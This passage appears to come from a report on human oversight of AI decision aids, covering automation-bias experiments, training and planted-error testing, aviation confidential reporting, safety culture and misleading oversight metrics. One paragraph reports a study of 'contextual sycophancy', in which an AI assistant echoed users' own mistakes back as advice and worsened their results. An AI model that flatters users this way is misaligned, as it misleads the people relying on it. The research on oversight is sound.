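Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first of these experiments in 2008. Twenty-four people supervised a process that ran by itself. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings. During training, some of them saw the aid make false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail.

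Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that people who had seen a diagnostic aid give false diagnoses checked its later ones more thoroughly. But they still trusted the aid when it reported no fault, and didn't look at the readings any more often during those times.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse. All participants practised finding faults by hand for one session and were warned that the aid could fail. During training with the aid, half also experienced two faults for which it raised no alarm. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

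| | Only warned | Experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups had only about a dozen people each, so the percentages are rough, but the gap at the first missed fault is too large to be chance. The gap had almost closed by the second, apparently because one miss during the test taught the warned group what the others had learned in training. The training let people experience their first failure where it couldn't hurt anyone. Without such training, a radiologist whose CT tool has never visibly failed would first see it fail on a real patient's scan.

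The training also had no effect on the kind of error it didn't include, which supports the advice in the previous section to practise with both false flags and silent failures.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested a larger group of 88 students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. At the end of the session, the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen it fail earlier, 2 followed this diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. This is a large relative difference, but two more errors among the students who had seen the aid fail would have made it statistically unconvincing.

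Those who had seen the early failure checked more throughout the session, which lasted up to two hours. They looked up 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Trust in the aid partly recovered among those who had seen the failure, but they kept checking.

More checking doesn't always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading that contradicted it. Four of the five couldn't properly report what they had seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. A radiologist can scroll through every image of a scan while thinking about the next scan, and a log of opened images would still record a full check.

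### Telling people about automation bias

A warning costs much less than a simulator session. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students, alone or in pairs, did tasks based on flying an aircraft. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right, so they could check it with a glance at the gauges.

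One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second that they must, and a third was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second person.

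Explaining to people the error of following wrong instructions reduced it by about a third, whereas ordering them to check had no clear effect. But even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation didn't reduce errors of omission. A radiologist who attends a talk on automation bias might therefore question more flags but still miss as many unflagged bleeds.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that experts have it too. If "prevent" means "eliminate", this is compatible with the experiments above, in which some errors fell, sometimes by a lot, and others did not change.

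### What a course in AI literacy achieves

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had received 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

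Doctors with unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases would be about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

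The trial can't show whether the literacy course helped, because every doctor had taken it and, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The trial does show that a certificate from a 20-hour course is poor evidence that its holder will catch a serious error.

In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, both groups had also been through the training. Doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and doctors without it scored 42.6%, so the 29-point gap measures the value of the AI. Access made almost no difference in the GPT-4 trial described earlier, but this contrast is not clear evidence that training helps. Doctors without AI scored 74% in that trial and 43% in this one, which left the AI far more room to help.

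Even after a lecture on AI, people seem unable to tell whether it has influenced them for better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did. This study also had no untrained group for comparison.

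Courses may need to cover a hazard specific to chatbots. Pesapane's advice to form one's own view before looking at the AI's output makes sense for the CT tool, which isn't given the radiologist's view. But a person who types their view into a chatbot may get it back as advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in a survival exercise with help from an AI assistant. The larger the share of their own mistakes that reappeared in its advice, the worse their final rankings were.

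### Answering for the result

People seem to check less when they feel the machine has taken over responsibility. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who thought the aid relieved them of responsibility for events made more errors of both omission and commission. This is only a correlation, among 39 students, but it suggests that giving responsibility back to people might help.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make with an automated aid. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied what they were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. Accountability for speed didn't have this benefit.

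Organisations often choose the kind of accountability that didn't improve checking. A hospital that reviews radiologists on scans per hour is holding them accountable for speed, even if their job descriptions mention careful oversight. To hold them accountable for accuracy, it first has to measure how often they catch the AI tool's mistakes.

The result may not apply to professionals. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they already felt accountable for their performance and strategy checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps being licensed already makes pilots feel most of the accountability that an experimenter could add. However, the researchers looked for the link between feeling accountable and checking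 after seeing the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

Skitka's students could also correct the aid's errors by looking at a gauge, so the benefit may not extend to those that people have no time to catch.

### Fictitious threats at the airport

Threat image projection, the airport test mentioned earlier, measures accuracy on a task where real targets almost never appear. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message says the item was fake, and the screener checks the bag's image again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss. The system records the result either way.

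The method is meant to counteract people's strong tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and stop searching sooner. Fictitious weapons let screeners see threats more often, and the messages provide feedback they seldom get from real bags.

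Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when they returned to searching for rare ones. The practice worked partly by making people more willing to report a target, so some of the improvement comes with more false alarms. These do more harm on head scans, where they lead to repeat scans and frightened patients, than at an airport, where staff can easily open a few extra bags.

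The scores are not simple to interpret. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether airports could use them to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling a large amount of data on each person, using a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find, and allowing for how difficult each image is. A gun seen from the side in a half-empty bag, for example, is much easier to find than one seen end-on behind a laptop. It is harder still to show that the method leads screeners to find more real bombs, because hardly any pass through.

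### Planting AI errors in a hospital or a plant

A hospital could plant old, unflagged scans with known bleeds in the reading list. In the invented figures used earlier, a radiologist reads 50 unflagged scans per shift, and one in 362 shows a bleed. Planting one scan per shift would raise the rate to about one in 45 and give the radiologist 2% more unflagged scans to read.

Judging an individual radiologist would take months. One who truly catches 80% of planted bleeds could easily catch 12 to 19 of the first 20. After 200 shifts, the likely range narrows to 149–171 out of 200, or about 74% to 86%. The hospital could measure the whole department much sooner by combining everyone's results.

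The hardest part might be finding the scans. Ideally they would show bleeds that the tool missed, but it misses a bleed in only 5 of every 2,000 scans, so a library of 200 would require 80,000 scans with verified diagnoses. Several hospitals could pool their scans. Otherwise, the hospital could use bleeds the tool caught and hide the flag, but these would probably be easier to see, which would inflate the radiologists' scores.

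A planted scan also has to pass as a real patient's. The software would need to give it a plausible name and history, stop the report before it reached the emergency department, and then immediately tell the radiologist that the scan was planted. Planted scans must not delay real ones, so the hospital would want to stop using them when the queue is long. But then it would never measure how well radiologists catch errors under pressure, when they are most likely to miss them. Simulated busy shifts could partly measure this.

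The hospital should plant false flags too, and count how often radiologists wrongly report a bleed. Otherwise a radiologist could get a perfect score by calling everything suspicious. Planted errors could also damage trust in a good tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI system make mistakes, even though its performance was within the expected range. A message that separates planted errors from the tool's own record might help, but nobody seems to have tested this in a reading room.

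At the nuclear plant described in the previous section, planting errors is riskier because the operator is controlling a running process. The plant could display a wrong recommendation about water flow during steady operation, leave every real reading untouched, and block the command if the operator accepted it. But this would still take up attention that the operator might suddenly need. Planting a silent failure would require inventing a fault and feeding false readings to the person controlling the reactor, so it should be done in the simulator.

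### Training compared with redesigning the task

Instead of training people to resist a misleading display, designers can change the display. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used much the same test as Qazi and colleagues, with 72 AI-trained doctors and serious errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

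The traffic light varied from case to case, whereas Skitka's useless "Verify" prompt appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, and so gave no clue about which ones to check. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure. The researchers had also written the errors themselves, and other models could probably spot them. A real mistake by one language model is more likely to be shared by the others, and the light would then be green.

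Other changes to the display have helped less. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that showed more or less detail. The interface affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Overall, they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. By the formula given earlier, overseers like these reduce errors only if the AI is wrong at least 42% of the time. This model was wrong 25% of the time, so their overrides raised the error rate to at least 36%.

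The same danger applies to training. A course that makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject a larger share of wrong advice, and may look like a success if nobody counts the correct advice they also reject. Scoring the final diagnosis on every case partly avoids this problem in the trials with planted errors.

A more thorough redesign is to hide the AI's answer and ask people a smaller question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 items where the AI's confidence was low. Showing people the AI's top two answers improved their accuracy when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, a sign of over-reliance. People who answered parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. However, they were 25 points less accurate than the first group on the items the AI got right, and not significantly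 better on the ones it got wrong.

Giving the aid less to do may not help either. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that took over more or less of the fault-finding task and found automation bias with all of them.

None of these studies tested training and redesign side by side, and their scores aren't comparable. Redesign reaches a locum on their first night and doesn't wear off between refresher courses. It's less clear how long training lasts, because the Berlin experiments followed people for two hours at most after they had seen a failure. Training has the better evidence for the CT tool's worst error, since having experienced a missed alarm was the only thing in these experiments that clearly made people notice the next one. That effect would be very valuable if it transferred from students with a simulated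 spacecraft to radiologists at night, but results from students don't always transfer. Accountability, for example, didn't have the same effect on airline pilots.

A hospital group could test whether training helps its own radiologists catch the tool's mistakes. One set of radiologists would practise on scans the tool missed and another set wouldn't, and both would then get one planted scan per shift. Each set would have to read about 150 planted scans to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 75%. With ten radiologists in each set, that would take 15 shifts each, or somewhat more because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. Repeating the measurement six months later would show whether any effect had lasted.

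## How safety culture keeps oversight working

Radiologists who can catch the CT tool's mistakes also have to be willing to act when they see one, perhaps at three in the morning with 40 scans waiting. Whether they are willing depends a good deal on how the hospital has treated people who slowed the work down before.

An organisation's safety culture shows in what its people do when safety takes time or money. On the US aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent every airborne plane to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm, who studied how organisations avoid failure, described the incident in 1995.

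Formal definitions of safety culture are broader. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), the term came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, and an early nuclear industry definition includes values, attitudes, perceptions and competencies as well as patterns of behaviour. Of these, behaviour is the easiest for an outsider to check.

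### Why a trained person may not override

Radiologists and plant operators who have the training and formal authority to override an AI system may still not do it, partly because of production targets. The time an override takes shows up in the shift's figures, but its usual benefit, preventing an accident, does not. During the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, two connected platforms kept pumping oil after the first explosion, feeding the fire. Accounts usually attribute this partly to their managers' reluctance to stop production without approval from shore.

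Fear of blame is another reason. Pilots, like the radiologists discussed earlier, can be blamed for following the AI or for ignoring it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* warns that they may therefore agree with it whenever a situation isn't clear-cut. They may also leave their doubts out of incident reports, because admitting that they thought the AI might be right but relied on their own experience could sound bad in court. This fear seems reasonable, since the mock jurors described earlier were harshest on radiologists who had dismissed a correct flag.

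The paper's evidence is thin. Three experts used a 48-question survey of safety culture to judge how AI assistants that don't yet exist might change the answers, and they call the results speculative. They expected a large effect on reporting and just culture but a small one on managers' commitment to safety. The second estimate seems optimistic, since managers decide how many people to keep after the AI is introduced.

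A good record by the AI also discourages overrides, which is rational because a smaller share of the operator's suspicions will be justified. Suppose an operator becomes suspicious of 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 2% of its correct ones. If the AI is wrong once in 100 times, about 29% of the operator's suspicions are justified. If it improves to one error in 1,000, only about 4% are. The operator is as good as before at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, but now looks like someone who raises false alarms.

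Overriding an AI's recommendation can be the right policy even when the operator is probably wrong. If an uncaught error does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary override, a suspicion with only a 4% chance of being right is worth acting on. But 24 out of 25 such overrides will be unnecessary, and a manager who questions operators only about those will teach them to keep quiet. It would be better to review a random sample of all decisions, including accepted recommendations, and to judge each by what the operator could have known at the time.

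### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport, killing everyone aboard. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, grew out of this accident.

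Anyone involved in US aviation, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The report goes to NASA because the FAA, as the regulator, can punish people and NASA can't.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what protection the reporter gets. The FAA doesn't ask NASA who sent a report and won't use the report for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or licence suspension under four conditions:

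- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The proof is a strip from the top of the form with the reporter's name on it, which NASA stamps and returns without keeping a copy. (Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.)

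Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who may phone the reporter for details before removing the name. They combine reports of the same event, code the most useful ones for a public database and destroy the originals.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to those who can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports. The reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

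A 2014 European Union regulation requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain others to report specified events within 72 hours. Their employer must also have a system for voluntary reports of anything else. The employer appoints someone to handle the reports independently, analyses them, acts on any hazard and tells staff what it did.

The regulation relies on just culture, in which organisations don't punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Despite this protection, national criminal law can apply and an injured passenger can sue. The British version, *Protection of the information source*, requires each organisation to consult staff representatives and then write down how it will apply these principles.

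A European Commission review five years after the regulation took effect found more reports and more complete ones, but also difficulties in putting just culture into practice.

### Adapting it to AI

When a radiologist finds a bleed that the CT tool missed, the patient comes to no harm, so the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't apply. But the hospital has evidence of a fault that could kill a later patient. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations using AI should make such near misses easy to report, and use the reports to create new tests, change the interface and guide operators.

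A radiologist who notices a bleed that the AI tool missed could report it by pressing a button that attaches the scan, the software version and the tool's output, then adding a sentence on how they noticed it. A report from a radiologist who almost accepted the tool's result would be just as useful. If reporting takes ten minutes, people will probably report only the dramatic cases.

One hospital may see too few near misses to recognise a pattern. Suppose the tool misses five bleeds in every 2,000 scans and radiologists catch three of them. Suppose also that a tenth of the misses they catch come from one fault, such as a bad reaction to a scanner update. A hospital with 2,000 scans a month would see this fault about once every three months, while thirty hospitals with the same tool would together see it nine times a month. Without a shared system, each hospital could warn only its own staff,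 like the airline that warned only its own pilots.

The vendor needs the reports too, but it shouldn't be the only one to hold them because it has a commercial reason to play them down. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the AI Act by separating it from liability and setting up independent investigators, as aviation does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends a reporting system for harm from AI and gives ASRS as an example of confidential reporting.

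AI makes confidentiality harder to protect because the software logs who did what. NASA can return the strip with the reporter's name, but a hospital needs to keep its logs for investigations. It could let only the safety team link a near miss to a person, and forbid managers from searching the logs for someone to discipline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which summarises discussions among about 240 aviation professionals, recommends a similar limit on safety data that AI has analysed. It also recommends keeping the original report beside any AI-written summary, since a summary can omit important details.

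Investigators can recommend redrawing an ambiguous chart, but they may never learn why the CT tool missed a particular bleed. They may then be tempted to close the case as "user error", because they can explain only the radiologist's part. The report form should therefore allow "cause unknown" as a finding.

The hospital can still act on an unexplained failure. It can keep the scan, run it again on the same version of the AI and look for similar cases. If eight unexplained misses all involve patients with metal implants, the hospital can require a second reader for all patients with such implants while the vendor investigates. The report should stay open until somebody has put a safeguard in place and checked that it works, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

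Just culture takes operators' experience and training into account when judging them for accepting a wrong AI output. An operator who was never taught how the AI fails therefore has a strong defence, and more of the responsibility falls on the employer. One way to judge the operator is to give several colleagues the same case, mixed in with others, and see how many make the same mistake.

### What the UK nuclear industry has proposed

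The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy* is one of the few industry documents to deal directly with disagreement between people and AI. It is a special interest group's outline of a future strategy, not adopted policy, and the group reaches more than 130 organisations. One of its six parts covers governance, ethics and "psychological safety", people's confidence that they can speak up without being punished or humiliated. The group wants the industry to define measures of psychological safety and reporting channels, especially for cases where AI output conflicts with human judgement.

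It doesn't say what the measures or channels would be. A plant could start by asking operators anonymously whether, in the past three months, they had disagreed with the AI and kept quiet. For the channel, the plant could let operators record their disagreement and phone someone who isn't responsible for the shift's output when a supervisor tells them to follow a doubtful recommendation.

One of the group's reasons is that AI needs trustworthy data, which an organisation won't have if its staff are afraid to report problems accurately. But the same outline proposes a new operating model with proportionally fewer people in safety management, supplemented by AI. The reporting channel won't be much use if the plant cuts the people who take the reports.

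The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) says that regulation in the nuclear sector punishes failure but can't reward success, so people use complex procedures to protect themselves and excellent paperwork to excuse poor results. Operators could easily use AI recommendations in the same way, since anyone who follows one can always say they followed procedure.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

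Researchers have long disagreed about how much a good culture can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island accident, that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so the effects spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

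Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues responded with what became high reliability theory. They studied organisations with very few serious failures, in air traffic control, on aircraft carriers and at a nuclear plant. They found that a carrier's crew combines central control with freedom to improvise. The crew follows the chain of command in routine work, but when things get busy, whoever knows most makes the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. These organisations also trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and looked for small errors before they grew.

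If a tightly coupled plant installs the AI tool from the training example, which recommends changes to the flow of water, Perrow's theory predicts new kinds of accident. A drifting sensor might distort both the tool's recommendation and the alarm that would have exposed the error. Adding a second AI to check the first could increase the danger, because both may miss the same errors and operators would have two systems to understand. Better training and reporting would not remove this danger, so the plant should simplify the system, slow it down or leave the tool out.

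High reliability theory predicts that the plant can stay safe if it keeps up the habits that made it safe before. On this theory, the AI is most dangerous when it weakens the organisation around it. The organisations La Porte's group studied knew their technology extremely well, but nobody knows a learned model that thoroughly, and updates can change it faster than operators learn its faults. A plant that used the tool to justify a smaller crew would also lose its spare staff.

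The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined near misses with US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's theory, although none of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion. A plant that runs for thirty years without an accident is consistent with either theory, since Perrow expected such accidents to be rare.

*Regulating for Normal AI Accidents* (2018) argues that even AI with a narrow task is prone to these accidents, because it is often part of a tightly coupled, opaque network. How tightly it is coupled depends on how an organisation uses it. A CT tool that only highlights possible bleeds is loosely coupled to the rest of the hospital, since a radiologist can ignore it. If it also reorders the reading list, pages the surgeons and books the operating theatre, one false flag can disrupt the care of several patients before anyone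 has looked at the scan. The hospital can limit this by requiring a person to confirm the bleed before the later steps begin.

### Measures that can mislead

An organisation can track how often people override the AI, what share of those overrides turn out to be correct, how long each review takes and how many reports staff submit each month. None of these figures is easy to interpret on its own.

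A falling override rate may mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. Suppose the AI at the plant makes 10,000 recommendations a year. Last year 5% were wrong, and operators overrode 60% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. The table compares two explanations for a fall this year. In one, 2% of recommendations are wrong, and operators override wrong and correct ones at the same rates as last year. In the other, the AI hasn't changed, but operators override only 30% of wrong recommendations and 0.7% of correct ones.

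| | Last year | This year, better AI | This year, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 300 | 120 | 150 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 95 | 98 | 67 |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 200 | 80 | 350 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, although the operators who check less let through more than four times as many errors. They even look better when judged by the share of their overrides that were right, because people who override only when they are certain are seldom wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the plant needs the last row of the table, which it can estimate by reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations or by planting errors in the simulator.

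Judging an override can also be difficult. Once the operator has changed the water flow, nobody sees what would have happened under the AI's recommendation. The plant could replay the event in its simulator, but in some cases it will still be unclear whether the override was right.

A radiologist may review a scan quickly because they are skilled or because they are skimming, and a long review may reflect careful thought or a phone call taken with the scan left open. Average review times don't distinguish these cases. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each of nine scans and leaves the tenth open for half an hour, the average is nearly five minutes. The hospital should look at the shortest reviews, especially late in a shift, and compare them with how many planted bleeds the radiologist catches.

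Aviation organisations disagree on whether more reports are good news. The European Commission's review counted a rise in reports among the regulation's achievements. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which covers 2,079 reports, treats a fall as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though it also includes a plan to check for "reporting fatigue". Either could be right, because the number of reports depends both on how many hazards there are and on whether staff trust the system enough to keep reporting them.

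The number of reports also depends on the amount of activity. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%, but far fewer aircraft were flying during the pandemic. A hospital should count near-miss reports per 1,000 scans and compare them with the number of tool errors its audits find. If an audit finds that radiologists caught 30 of the tool's misses but reported only three, the hospital has a reporting problem, however low its monthly total is.

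Planted errors can test how an organisation responds as well as whether an individual notices them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends introducing controlled faults into realistic work to test whether the wider system detects them, limits the damage, escalates and recovers. In a hospital drill, a radiologist might report three planted misses of the same kind, and the safety officer could measure how long it takes someone to recognise the pattern and restrict the AI tool. If managers turned any of these measures into a target, staff would soon learn to meet it without improving oversight. For example, a radiologist required to override 3% of results could do so without reading any scan more carefully.

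### Is "safety culture" an excuse for bad design?

The main objection to safety culture is that the idea is vague enough to explain any accident. If a patient dies, investigators can always conclude that the hospital's culture was weak and cite the death as proof. Blaming culture also suits the people who designed or bought the system, because putting up posters about speaking up costs much less than building a new interface or hiring another radiologist.

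The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how attention can shift away from design. Software on the aircraft could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* reports that several pilots said publicly after the first crash that the crew should have known what to do, and that the need to change the design was accepted only after the second. Better attitudes among pilots would not have fixed the software's reliance on one sensor. But the paper also blames Boeing's own safety culture, and a company's safety culture shows in how the people who approve its designs choose between safety and cost.

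In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety technology at the energy company Equinor, object to relying on people as the last barrier. They criticise much AI risk management for taking for granted that human oversight is feasible. They would assess AI with the methods the oil and gas industry already uses for major accidents, which consider equipment, operators' tasks and the organisation together. Engineered barriers should be as independent of one another as practicable, so that one failure doesn't disable several. For example, an AI tool that helps operators through a flood of alarms should not be able to block an emergency shutdown.

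The approach is still a framework without practical tools, but it puts the work in a sensible order. If the CT tool shows "no result" and "no bleed" the same way, the hospital should get the display changed before it asks radiologists to be more vigilant. That also depends on culture, because someone has to report the confusing display and someone with a budget has to respond.

A fairly concrete way for a hospital to assess its safety culture is to go through last year's incident reports and count how many led to a change in the tool, the staffing or the workflow, and how many led only to an email reminding radiologists to take care. If 20 reports about the same type of missed bleed led only to 20 reminders, the hospital has a reporting system but a poor safety culture.
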